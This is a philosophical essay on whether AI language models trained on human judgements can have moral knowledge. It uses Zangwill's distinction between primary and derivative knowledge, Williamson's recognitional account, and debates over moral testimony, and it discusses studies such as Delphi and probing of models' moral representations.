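# Whether learned AI models can have moral knowledge, and how it differs from knowledge by testimony or induction

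## The question and what it presupposes

Moral knowledge is knowledge that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required, and a verdict is a judgement to that effect. Philosophers have long asked how people acquire moral knowledge. The same question now arises for computer models that learn from large amounts of human writing, because they answer moral questions in plain language and their answers often match ours. These models can produce correct verdicts, but it is much less clear whether they know that the acts they condemn are wrong. If they do, it is also unclear whether they know this through what makes the acts wrong or only at second hand, from what people have said or from a pattern in people's verdicts.

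A man falsely tells his aunt that he needs money for an operation. She gives him her savings and he spends them on himself. Someone describes this to a model and asks whether the man did anything wrong, and the model answers that he did. Hardly anyone would dispute the answer, but a coin toss would have given the same one half the time. What would have to be true for the model to know that the man did wrong?

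The act is presumably wrong because the man deceived his aunt for gain. A non-moral fact that makes an act right or wrong is the act's ground, and the philosopher Nick Zangwill maintains in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* (2017) that every wrong act has one. Someone who grasps the ground and knows through it that the act is wrong has primary moral knowledge, while someone who relies only on another person's word or a pattern in past verdicts has at best derivative moral knowledge.

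### What it takes to know something

Nobody can know what is false, and most philosophers think that nobody can know what they do not believe. (Whether a model believes anything is disputed. Suppose for now that it has some state that does the work of a belief.) True belief is still not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does land tails, and William still did not know that it would. Knowledge, then, is true belief that is not right merely by luck. This much is close to common ground: the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* finds the thought in writers from Bertrand Russell onwards. They disagree about what keeps the luck out, and three accounts matter here:

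- On the justification account, the believer must have good enough reasons or evidence for the belief.
- On the reliability account, the belief must come from a process that produces mostly true beliefs.
- On the safety account, the belief could not easily have been false.

No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance, and each of these has problems. Around 770 CE, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks towards it, and happens to find water under a rock at that spot. The traveller had a justified true belief that there was water there, but it was true by luck. Reliability has a similar problem. Suppose Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is a reliable process, yet he seems not to know that he is looking at a barn. Safety explains why, because he could easily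 have been looking at a fake. But safety depends on which possibilities count as near enough to matter, and nobody has a precise rule for that.

The choice between justification and reliability matters for a model. Some defenders of justification hold that it depends entirely on the believer's mental states, and on that view a model without mental states has no justification for anything. Reliability is a weaker requirement. Fred Dretske, one of its defenders, wanted an account on which a frog or a dog could know things without sophisticated reasoning. On such an account, there is no obvious reason to deny that a model has knowledge just because it cannot justify its answers.

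Safety is the most useful of the three for the aunt's case because it suggests changing the story. Imagine a crude model that condemns any act whose description mentions an elderly relative and a sum of money. It gets the aunt's case right. Had the man really needed the operation and honestly asked for help, the model would have condemned him all the same. Its verdict is true, but only because the story happened to be one in which its rule of thumb works. (A general verdict, such as that it is wrong to cheat people out of their savings, needs a slightly different test. If it is true at all it may be true in every possible situation, so one has to ask whether the same way of reaching verdicts could easily have led to a false one.)

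People also use "know" more loosely. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer may be the number who write "Vienna". In that sense, the model knows that the nephew did wrong as soon as it answers correctly, and the question of whether it can have moral knowledge is settled. Research on language models has often used the word in much this sense, counting a model as knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) object that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg. They adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to models. The strictest notion of belief among them requires a model to accept whatever follows from a claim and nothing that contradicts it. By this standard, a model that condemned the nephew in one wording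 and excused him in another would not believe that he did wrong, and so could not know it.

Their version of the justification account is more lenient. It counts a model as justified if the way it reached its answer can be partly interpreted, and a rationale that the model produces afterwards may be enough. That standard seems too weak, since such a rationale may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge, so some of the disagreement over what models know is about what the word means.

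### The assumption that some verdicts are true

This report assumes that some moral verdicts are true and that people know some of them, including the verdict on the nephew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* likewise treats moral knowledge as, roughly, justified true moral belief. It reports that defenders think we should start by assuming such knowledge exists because people talk as though moral claims could be true or false, offer evidence for them, and draw logical conclusions from them. These points do not settle the matter. The best-known reason for doubt is that informed, sincere people still disagree about questions such as euthanasia and capital punishment. Some of that disagreement may come from differences over religion or the facts, and some from bias. The nephew's conduct is not controversial, which is a good reason for using it as the example.

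Moral sceptics hold that nobody has moral knowledge, so on their view the model has none either. They can still ask whether its verdicts respond to the same features of a case as a thoughtful person's do. Others hold that moral verdicts express attitudes rather than describe facts. For them, the question becomes whether the model has such attitudes and whether those attitudes respond to the grounds for the verdict. Some of them still speak of true moral beliefs, using "true" in a thin sense.

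One can also study models while leaving moral truth aside. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes experiments that test whether a model's answers are reasonable, rather than whether they match a list of correct verdicts. By "reasonable", Lazar means well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. This avoids having to decide who is right about euthanasia, for example. But a reasonable answer can still be mistaken, so a good result on such a test does not by itself show that the model has moral knowledge.

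### Three kinds of learner

What a model could know depends partly on what its training gave it, and "trained on human judgements" covers very different things.

At one extreme is a lookup table, a list of descriptions with a human verdict beside each. Its makers enter the aunt's case and write "wrong" next to it. The table gives the right answer for exactly that description, but returns nothing if someone changes "aunt" to "uncle". Even if it were perfectly reliable about every act it lists, we would not say that it knows anything, any more than we would say that a cookery book knows how long to boil an egg.

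A verdict predictor starts from the same material, descriptions of acts paired with human verdicts but no reasons, but it can deal with new cases. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the verdicts in the examples, and its designers then test it on examples they held back. The best-known verdict predictor is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. On unseen examples it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model OpenAI released in 2020.

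"Correct" here means that Delphi's output agreed with the judgements people had supplied. The figure measures reliability about right and wrong only if those people were themselves mostly right, which is plausible for bears and children but less so for matters on which whole societies have been prejudiced. Delphi is also not a pure verdict predictor, because Jiang and colleagues built it on a language model that had already learned from a great deal of other text. A system trained only on descriptions and verdicts would have had to learn English from them as well. The pure verdict predictor is an idealisation, but it helps in working out what a system could learn from verdicts alone.

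The general language models behind today's chatbots learn in stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The text includes news reports, novels, sermons, court judgments, philosophy and arguments between strangers, so it includes people's reasons as well as their verdicts. In feedback training, people or other models compare answers to the same question, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write principles for how the model should behave. They have the model criticise and revise its own answers using these principles, or judge which of two answers fits them better, and then train on the results. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" is the main example.

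Researchers have not settled how much of a model's moral ability comes from each stage of training. Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's poor score as a sign that models need explicit moral teaching. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) found evidence against this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They took models fresh from pretraining and used an algorithm that searches, without human verdicts, for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model. On Delphi's own collection of judgements and a second benchmark, this method did better than every pretrained model and chatbot they compared it with. Models they then trained on these labels did at least as well as models trained on human labels. So pretraining alone seems to leave a model with something close to people's verdicts. But the algorithm recovers only labels, so the result does not show that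 the model reaches those verdicts from the grounds for them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model's abstract principles and its concrete judgements diverged.

Pretraining also doesn't settle whose moral verdict a model will give. A model that has only learned to continue text can continue a judge's ruling, but it can as readily continue a memoir in which a swindler claims the victim deserved it. Lazar describes such a model as a superposition of many possible characters, one of which later training brings to the fore. An experiment by Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury gives some support to this. They wrote graded series of statements, each a little more worth choosing than the last, and checked whether a model was more likely to choose the better ones over an unrelated statement. One purely pretrained model scored 10% for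 coherence, while the best fully trained models scored between 70% and 80%. If knowledge requires safety, a verdict that would have flipped with a slight change in the surrounding text is not knowledge.

### What "without access to the grounds" means

A natural doubt about all these systems is that they learn verdicts without access to the grounds for them, though the shortcoming is different in each system.

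A lookup table never uses the grounds as reasons. The entry for the aunt's case may contain the words "there is no operation", but only as part of a string to match, and a case number would work just as well.

A verdict predictor is in a better position, because the description it receives contains the ground. But the description also includes other details, such as that the victim was an aunt, the money was her savings and the story was a medical one, and nothing in the training identifies which detail led people to answer "wrong". Enough varied examples can rule out some of these details. If people cleared honest nephews and condemned lying strangers, a model that relies on family ties will make mistakes, and training will correct them. But if deceit always occurs with some other feature, it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone which of the two matters. Even when Delphi succeeded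 with the bear, it may have weighed the child's life against the bear's, or it may have learned that phrases containing "save" usually go with approval.

The predictor also gets help from whoever wrote the description, because the writer had already picked out most of what was morally relevant when choosing what to mention. Lazar thinks that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already done almost all of this selection. The aunt's case took three short sentences, and the first two establish the lie.

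The complaint against a general language model has to be different, because people in its training text often say which facts are grounds for a verdict, for example that what he did was wrong because she trusted him and he lied to her. One might still object that the model has never trusted anyone or lost any money, so it has encountered deceit and loss only as words. Or one might suspect that it doesn't use the reasons in its training text. Its verdict on the nephew could come from how often people condemn stories like his, and any explanation from how often people explain such condemnations by pointing to a lie. The explanation would then contain the right reason, even though that reason had played no part in the verdict.

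Even if the reasons do play a role, the model got them from other people, and a written principle against deceiving anyone is also testimony. Lazar asks, but does not answer, whether moral reasoning learned through such training amounts to the "right" kind of moral knowledge. The fact that the reasons came from others cannot be enough to rule this out. Children get most of their reasons from parents, teachers and stories, and we do not usually conclude that they fail to understand why cheating is wrong.

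## Grounds: primary and derivative moral knowledge

If a model can get its reasons from other people, as children do, the important question is how its verdicts are connected to the facts that make acts wrong. Nick Zangwill gives an account of what that connection should be for people, and the main doubt about models starts from it.

### The because constraint

Zangwill calls his principle the because constraint. It has two halves, one about moral facts and one about moral judgements:

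- If something has a moral property, there is some natural property that makes it so.
- If people judge that something has a moral property, they should think that there is some natural property that makes it so.

His example is the Roman emperor Caligula. If Caligula did something bad, then something made it bad, perhaps the pleasure he took in causing pain for its own sake. People who judge that he did something bad should also think that something made it bad.

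Someone can respect the facts and still break the rule about judging. In an earlier essay (2006), Zangwill imagines a speaker who says that Billy is bad and, when asked why, replies that there is no reason and he just is. Billy may well be bad, and if so something makes him bad, but the speaker is not entitled to say so. Zangwill thinks this is worse than prejudice, since a person who says that Barry is bad because he has blue eyes at least has a ground in mind, even if an absurd one.

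Zangwill holds that the rule applies to moral judgements by their nature, though people can break it, just as they can steal while knowing that they shouldn't. He finds the same structure outside morality. A car is illegally parked because of where and when someone left it, and if a referee disallows a goal for offside, something must have made it offside.

"Natural" is an awkward word for the properties that make an act right or wrong. Zangwill settles on using it for mental states that are about something, such as intentions and beliefs, plus whatever physical or social facts also play a part. He considers using it to mean "non-moral", but that would include too much, since facts of arithmetic are non-moral and could hardly be what makes killing for fun wrong. In the nephew's case, the natural properties would include his intention to mislead her, her false belief and the loss of her savings.

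### Dependence, supervenience and evidence

The claim that moral facts depend on natural ones differs from the claim that they supervene on them. Supervenience means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way too. If one nephew did wrong and another did not, something else must also differ between the two cases. Roberts (2017) points out in *Depending on the Thick* that this tells us only that two sorts of facts vary together, not that one sort holds because of the other. Philosophers who separate the two claims usually think that dependence explains supervenience.

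Zangwill illustrates the gap with a religious example. Many people have thought that God would approve of every good thing and of nothing else, but that God's approval is not what makes those things good. On this view, goodness and God's approval always go together, but goodness depends on something else.

A model that predicts people's moral verdicts raises the same problem. Suppose those people never make a mistake. "Most of these people would call this wrong" is then true of exactly the wrong acts, but it isn't what makes any of them wrong. A model that predicted the verdicts perfectly would always give the right answer, but it might not have identified the grounds.

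A ground doesn't guarantee the verdict either. A poker player who bluffs deceives the others for gain but does nothing wrong, because they all agreed to play a game in which people bluff. Zangwill allows for such cases by holding that a ground makes an act wrong only if nothing defeats it. The absence of a defeater is a condition for the act to be wrong, but it is not part of what makes it wrong. For example, the nephew and his aunt were not playing poker, but that is not part of what made his act wrong. So judging new cases well requires knowing the ground and having some sense of what would defeat it.

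Zangwill also warns that the words "ground" and "reason" make it easy to confuse what makes an act wrong with what entitles someone to believe that it is wrong. Suppose an honest neighbour says only that the nephew treated his aunt terribly. The neighbour's word is an epistemic reason, a reason to believe that the nephew did wrong, while the ground is that he deceived her for gain. If nobody finds out about the lie, the ground still exists, but nobody has any reason to believe that he did wrong. Sometimes a single fact is both ground and epistemic reason, as when someone learns of the lie and concludes from it that the nephew did wrong.

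### Primary and derivative knowledge

The person who reasons from the lie grasps what makes the act wrong, and so has primary moral knowledge. The person who has only the neighbour's word has derivative moral knowledge at best, and the same is true of someone who has noticed that the nephew's schemes have always turned out to be wrong and assumes the latest one is too.

The words "primary" and "derivative" come from Zangwill's 2006 essay, which uses them to set aside two apparent exceptions to his constraint. The first is authority, which most philosophers now call testimony. Someone who regards Zak as a moral authority may believe him when he says that Zorro is virtuous, without knowing anything specific about Zorro. The second is induction. If everyone we have met from Evil Street has been bad, we may infer that Cruella, who lives there, is probably bad too. In both cases we assume that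 some natural properties make the person good or bad, but we don't know which. Zangwill calls such judgements derivative because he thinks they are possible only if somebody has judged in the ordinary way. He uses "primary" for knowledge that does not depend on other people in this way.

His distinction needs a small extension to cover models. In both of his examples the judge lacks the relevant facts, whereas a model that reads about the aunt is told about the lie. A person might also know all about the lie but accept that it was wrong only because a friend said so, which philosophers call pure moral deference. The definition therefore has to depend on whether the judge grasps that the lie made the act wrong, not just on whether the judge knows about the lie.

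The idea behind the distinction is much older. Aristotle separated knowing "the that" from knowing "the because". One of his examples in the *Posterior Analytics* is that planets don't twinkle, which he thought was because they are near. An observer who infers from their steady light that the planets are near knows that they are near, but the steady light is not why they are near. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle allows that a student of ethics may begin with "the that", provided the student has had a good upbringing. On this view, it isn't shameful to hold correct verdicts without their explanations, and it may be how everyone starts.

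In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes between cognition from data, which a person is given from outside, and cognition from principles. He describes a pupil who has memorized the whole of Christian Wolff's philosophy, including the proofs, but who does not know where to find another definition if someone disputes one. Kant compares this pupil to a plaster cast of a living human being.

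A model trained only to predict verdicts has at most Aristotle's "that", because nobody gave it any explanations. The worry about general language models is closer to the case of Kant's pupil, because they may repeat the correct reason without having used it to reach the verdict.

### The sceptical argument

The doubt about models can now take the form of an argument:

1. Primary moral knowledge requires judging an act wrong because of its ground.
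2. A model trained on verdicts learns only which descriptions go with which verdicts.
3. So whatever moral knowledge it has is derivative.
4. Derivative knowledge has conditions of its own, which a model may also fail.

The sceptical argument, if it works, shows that a model trained on verdicts cannot have primary moral knowledge, however good its answers are. This is a stronger claim than the usual caution about models. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, good answers to moral questions do not show that a system has the understanding or concern that normally lies behind a moral judgement, which leaves open whether it has them.

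Premise 4 leaves room for the still more sceptical conclusion that a model may have no moral knowledge at all if it fails the conditions for both testimony and induction. Testimony seems to need a source that deserves trust, and induction needs a fair sample of cases. Some philosophers add a moral condition. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes Robert Hopkins's view that testimony might make moral knowledge available but that people should not use it.

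Premise 2 is true by definition of the pure verdict predictor, at least as a description of its training data, but it is less plausible for real systems. Jiang and colleagues built a verdict predictor called Delphi. After a little further training, it beat the strongest comparison model on all five tasks of a benchmark covering justice, duty, virtue, utility and common-sense morality, by relative margins of 2.5% to 100.9%. What Delphi had learned was useful beyond the kind of question it was trained on, but this result does not show whether it had learned any grounds.

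Some evidence also comes from inside general language models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. Each covered one kind of moral concern, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The probes found six distinct patterns with a modest overlap, averaging 0.26 on a measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If the models had only a general signal for "morally bad", the six patterns should have been much the same. So these models distinguish kinds of wrong, which is more than a list of verdicts would require. But Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects the statistics of the training text. A model can also represent cruelty without using that representation to reach a verdict.

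The step from the first two premises to the conclusion has a further problem. The descriptions usually include the grounds, so a model may best match people's verdicts by responding to the same grounds they did. The sceptic has to show by experiment that the model relies on something else.

### Judging well without being able to say why

Premise 1 looks too demanding if it means that a person must be able to explain a verdict. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception, and come to no harm. Most said that this was wrong. Many gave reasons that did not fit the story, such as the risk to a child, and when the interviewer pointed this out they gave up the reason and kept the verdict. The name for this is moral dumbfounding. (Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many people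 do not believe the story's assurance that nothing bad will follow, so some participants may have had better reasons than they managed to express.)

People may be wrong about the siblings, but they also have trouble explaining verdicts that few would dispute. In Zangwill's example, many people are sure that it is wrong to cut up one person to save five, but have nothing more to say about why. He thinks they still meet the because constraint, which requires a basis for the verdict but not a theory that explains it. Their basis is that the act is cutting up one person to save five. They needn't have a view on whether this is wrong because it violates rights, because it has bad effects overall, or for no deeper reason.

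In harder cases, people cannot name even a basis. Roberts observes that we often make the overall judgement first. We sense something morally dubious about an action and look later, if at all, for the features that make it so. Zangwill considers a similar objection in his 2006 essay, about someone who is more certain that we should save a baby from a fire before an animal than of why this is right. His harsh reply is that people who have no basis in mind should withdraw the verdict. His milder reply is that they probably do have a basis, that the baby is human, but cannot say anything more about it.

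The milder reply also seems to me a better account of Roberts's cases, but it means that other people may have to discover whether someone has a basis. If a woman feels uneasy about a business deal and cannot say why, we can redescribe the deal without the misleading contract and see whether her unease goes away. If it does, the contract was probably her basis, whether or not she knew it.

The same method works for a model. How well a model can explain its verdict on the nephew does not establish whether it reached that verdict because of the lie.

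### Recognising wrongness

In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson (2022) considers someone who learns from the news that Alex was poisoned and judges that this was wrong. He rejects the common picture on which the person infers this verdict from two premises: that the poisoning fits some non-moral description, and that whatever fits this description is wrong.

Nobody notices making such an inference, and people are usually surer of the verdict than of any general rule. "Poisoning people is wrong", for instance, has exceptions, since it would not have been wrong to poison Hitler in 1939. Williamson's deeper objection is that the picture leads to a regress. To find out whether everything that fits a description is wrong, we have to imagine an act that fits it and judge whether that act is wrong, which is the ability the inference was meant to explain. Deriving the rule from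 a more basic rule only postpones the problem, and generalising from past cases requires verdicts on those cases.

Williamson concludes that people must have a capacity to recognise wrongness in particular cases, much as they recognise faces, furniture or rudeness. A morally competent person can see that a kick was wrong, just as an expert chess player can see that black is winning. These judgements still rest on evidence, and people can often cite some of it afterwards. People formulate general principles later and test them against cases.

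This is a serious objection to premise 1 if "because of its ground" means that the judge must infer the verdict from the ground and a principle. It does not defeat a weaker reading, which requires only that the judge respond to the ground. Someone who has learned to recognize deceit can do that without any principle in mind. Zangwill and Williamson still disagree about what comes first. Zangwill thinks we can reach a verdict only through the natural facts and a prior grasp of how they bear on right and wrong, and that this grasp does not come from experience.

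Williamson's account also suggests that some moral knowledge is neither primary nor derivative. He thinks of knowledge in terms of safety. We can recognise a friend's face without knowing which features we go by, and a judge might likewise recognise wrongness by responding to something that reliably accompanies its ground. The judge's verdicts could then be safe, and so count as knowledge, even if the judge neither grasped the ground nor relied on testimony or an inference from past verdicts. If so, a model could lack primary moral knowledge and still have moral knowledge that isn't derivative, and the sceptic's conclusion would not follow.

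This is probably the easiest way for a model to qualify, because trained networks are best at recognising patterns. But the crude model that would also condemn an honest nephew still does not qualify.

A sceptic might add that the same model, trained on the writings of a slave-owning society, would have approved of slavery. Williamson answers the parallel objection about people by noting that we know the earth is round even though we would have believed it was flat if flat-earthers had raised us, because that upbringing is too remote from our own to matter. His answer also works for a model's training, but it does not help a purely pretrained model whose verdict would change if the surrounding text were slightly different, because that possibility is not remote.

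### Grounds that are themselves moral

Roberts raises a different objection, about the grounds themselves. It starts from thick concepts, which both evaluate and describe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which praises a person and describes her as willing to face risk. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate with little or no description.

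Roberts agrees that every moral judgement needs a ground. Someone who called a film good but insisted that nothing about it made it good would not have mastered the word. But she denies that we can assume the grounds are ultimately non-moral. Suppose an act was wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person. "Gratuitous" means the harm was unjustified, and "innocent" means the person had done nothing wrong. Each explanation uses another evaluation, and she sees no guarantee that the explanations will end in purely non-moral terms. Her argument draws on shapelessness, the thesis that acts falling under a moral concept share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. She claims only that our concepts leave this possibility open, not that moral facts are like this.

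Zangwill replies that words like "kind" and "rude" describe people's psychology, and that the evaluation comes from what speakers and listeners already assume. For example, we can say without contradiction that someone is too kind to be a lion tamer. He accepts that some concepts are thick, such as the one we apply when we call a person a pig or a snake. But he thinks that however many moral properties rest on one another, they must eventually rest on natural facts.

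Sarah Stroud, reviewing *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory*, the volume that contains the 2006 essay, noticed that Zangwill shifts between two versions of the constraint. On the broad version, which is close to common sense, a bad person must be bad because of how she is in other respects. On the narrow version, which is more contentious, she must be bad because of her natural properties. Zangwill's own examples do not always support the narrow version. He says that Queen Isabella of Spain was bad because of her bigotry and intolerance, among other things, but it is not clear that these are non-moral properties.

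The sceptical argument can hold either way, because premise 1 makes sense even if the ground is that an act was cruel. The difference affects how hard the grounds are to learn. If Roberts's possibility is real, no checklist of non-moral features will be enough to identify cruelty, and a model would have to learn to apply the concept itself. A general language model at least has many examples of people using the word "cruel", whereas a pure verdict predictor has only the labels "right" and "wrong" to learn from.

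### Whether somebody has to know first

Zangwill describes people who get their moral knowledge from authority as parasitic on people who do not. If he is right, a chain of testimony must begin with someone who knew the verdict in some other way. Tristram McPherson argues more generally that testimony is good evidence only if the speaker knows what they are talking about, so not all moral knowledge can come from testimony.

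Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, thinks that philosophers have too quickly dismissed the opposite view, which he calls testimonial foundationalism. It holds that, at the most basic level, only being told that an act is wrong justifies us in believing that it is. Jones claims only that the view deserves a hearing, not that it is true. One of his arguments is that there are child prodigies in mathematics but apparently none in ethics, as we should expect if children can get moral justification only from other people. But we should expect the same if moral judgement takes long experience of life, so the argument is not very strong.

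The obvious difficulty concerns the first person ever to give moral testimony, whom Jones calls Ugg. Ugg tells Grugg that it is wrong to harm fellow cave dwellers. Nobody has told Ugg this, so on the foundationalist view he has no justification for believing it, and it is unclear how Grugg can learn it from him.

Jones answers with two cases from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In one, a creationist teacher gives her pupils an accurate lesson on evolution. She does not believe the theory and so does not know it, but her pupils can come to know it from her. In the other, a hospital wrongly tells Hans that brain surgery will make him hallucinate trees. He sees a real tree and mentions it to Bruno, who has heard nothing about the surgery. Hans is no longer justified in believing that the tree is there, yet Bruno seems to learn about it from him. Jones concludes that for a listener to gain knowledge,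 it is enough that the speaker is reliable. The speaker need not know the claim or even be justified in believing it.

These cases show that the speaker need not be a knower, but they do not show that a chain can work without any contact with the facts. Scientists had evidence for evolution before the teacher taught it, and Hans's eyes were working well. Something must also make Ugg reliable. If he says that harming people is wrong because he responds to the harm, he already meets much of what primary knowledge requires. Jones points out that every theory of moral knowledge must explain why our moral beliefs are reliable, and that a foundationalist can use an explanation from a rival theory. One such explanation is a pre-established harmony between our moral beliefs and the moral facts. That might make Ugg reliable without any grasp of grounds, but it is a large assumption.

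The case for models having moral knowledge does not depend on how this dispute turns out. Even if Zangwill is right that somebody has to know first, many of the people who wrote a model's training text presumably knew that swindling an aunt is wrong, and why. If testimonial foundationalism is correct, models and people differ less than the sceptic supposes, because people's moral beliefs also get their justification from what others have told them.

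## Moral knowledge by testimony

People learn most of what they know about history, medicine and places they have never visited from what others tell them. A model's training text is full of people saying which acts are wrong, so the model might gain moral knowledge in the same way, even if it doesn't understand why those acts are wrong. This depends on whether moral testimony can give knowledge, and on whether training a model is enough like telling it something.

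### How testimony gives knowledge

The main dispute about testimony is whether a hearer needs a positive reason to trust the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces it with two cases. If a friend who reports on sport, and whom you know to be reliable, tells you that your team won last night, you are clearly justified in believing her. It is less clear that you are justified if a stranger tells you the same thing.

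Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, think that a hearer needs a reason to trust a speaker and that this reason must not itself rest on testimony. On their view, learning from testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. You hear what your friend says, remember that her reports have usually been true, and infer that this one is true as well. Some reductionists require reasons to trust people in general, but nobody has time to check a fair sample of what they have heard about history or biology. Others require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. That requirement is easier to meet, but three-year-olds surely learn things from their parents without having had any chance to check their parents' record.

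Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it (a "defeater"), such as evidence that the speaker is drunk or often lies. This view easily explains how children learn from what they are told, but it seems to permit gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines finding a notebook, apparently in English, that aliens have dropped. It reports that hungry tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. You have no specific reason to doubt this, but it would be irrational to believe it when you know nothing about how aliens use notebooks. Lackey's own view borrows from both reductionism and non-reductionism. It requires the hearer to have some reason to trust the speaker, though not a strong one, and the speaker to actually be reliable.

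Neither view depends on what the testimony is about. In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) builds on this to defend the "No Difference Thesis", the claim that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they pass on warrant. McShane argues that all the major theories of testimony support this thesis. So anyone who thinks that moral testimony cannot give knowledge has to explain how it differs from other testimony.

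### Eleanor and Google Morals

Many people think moral testimony differs from testimony on other matters. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a friend she knows is trustworthy and reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Taking her friend's word on this seems odd, though nobody would have objected if Eleanor had asked whether animals can suffer.

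In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) describes a more extreme case, in which an app called Google Morals answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions, and we know it is reliable. We happily follow Google Maps to a restaurant, but something still seems wrong with a person who simply believes whatever Google Morals says.

Some kinds of reliance on others over moral questions are odder than others. Someone might stop eating meat because a biologist says that animals feel more pain than we thought, but they are deferring on a question of biology. Someone else might ask a priest whether to tell their parents an unwelcome truth because they already value both honesty and respect for parents and want help weighing them. Howell finds it most troubling when a person adopts a new value on another's word. The philosophical puzzle is about pure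 moral deference, where the person already knows the relevant non-moral facts.

### Unavailable or unusable

Philosophers who think pure moral deference is defective are called pessimists, and Robert Hopkins divides them into two camps. On Unavailability views, moral testimony never makes knowledge available to the hearer. On Unusability views, it can, but some further norm makes it wrong for the hearer to rely on it. Only an Unavailability view implies that a model taught by testimony would have no moral knowledge.

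One argument for Unavailability is that moral knowledge is a skill. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by hearing how it is done, and being kind without being patronising also takes practice. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, replies that only some moral knowledge is a skill, and that one person can tell another the fact that we should be kind rather than patronising.

A better argument is that we cannot identify reliable moral advisers. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a moral adviser only by using our own moral judgement. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that the same is true of eyesight. I can check whether you see well only by looking for myself, yet I can still learn from you what you saw. The lack of an independent check would also count against relying on our own moral judgement, which is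 what pessimists want us to do. And we can often test people on questions we can judge, then trust them on harder ones.

The oddity of moral deference does not seem to come mainly from the possibility that the source is unreliable. Disagreement among sensible people might be a defeater for a friend's testimony about eating meat, but it cannot explain the oddity in general. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, and Howell notes that believing this on someone's say-so seems even worse than deferring on a controversial question. He also describes a person with amnesia who discovers that he used to think abortion wrong. This person has no reason to suspect his earlier self of lying or of being a worse judge than he is now, but it would still be strange for him simply to readopt the belief.

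The Unusability view fits these cases better. Hopkins suggests that morality requires us to grasp the reasons behind a moral view for ourselves, and someone else's word alone cannot give us that grasp. On Hills's view, a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth because he does not do it for the reasons that make it right. Howell thinks the fault lies in the person's character. A generous person wants to give and feels glad to have given, but a belief taken from an app may not be connected to such desires and feelings.

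Howell does not accept the argument about acting for the wrong reasons. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell says Sally acts for the right reason, and that it does not matter how she learned that lying is wrong. A pessimist could reply that the fact that lying is wrong is not what makes it wrong, so Sally is closer to the ideal than Bobby but has not reached it.

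However this turns out, all these norms are about how a good person should think and act. They are compatible with Eleanor knowing that eating meat is wrong, and with a model having derivative moral knowledge.

### The optimists

Optimists think there is no special problem with moral testimony. Karen Jones describes a man, Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. The women he lives with say that some of the people who want to join their household are sexist. Peter cannot see why, even after they explain. Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

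Sliwa argues that we rely on moral testimony whenever we take moral advice. Suppose, for example, that Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more than Sara's. They would benefit if the answer were yes, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. Thinking harder might not help, because self-interest could distort that thinking too.

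According to Sliwa, Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one person's word about a controversial question, when plenty of equally trustworthy friends would have told her the opposite. Believing whichever expert you happened to ask about whether a disputed painting is a real Monet would be just as unreasonable. In other cases, the problem is that the person needs to ask at all. If a man phones a friend to find out whether saving a drowning child matters more than his expensive suit, his need to ask is alarming, but given his ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do.

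This explanation fits the idea that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Eleanor could easily have asked someone else and come to believe something false, whereas almost anyone would have told her that it is wrong to swindle an aunt. If Sliwa is right, testimony can give moral knowledge where reliable people agree and is much less likely to do so where they don't.

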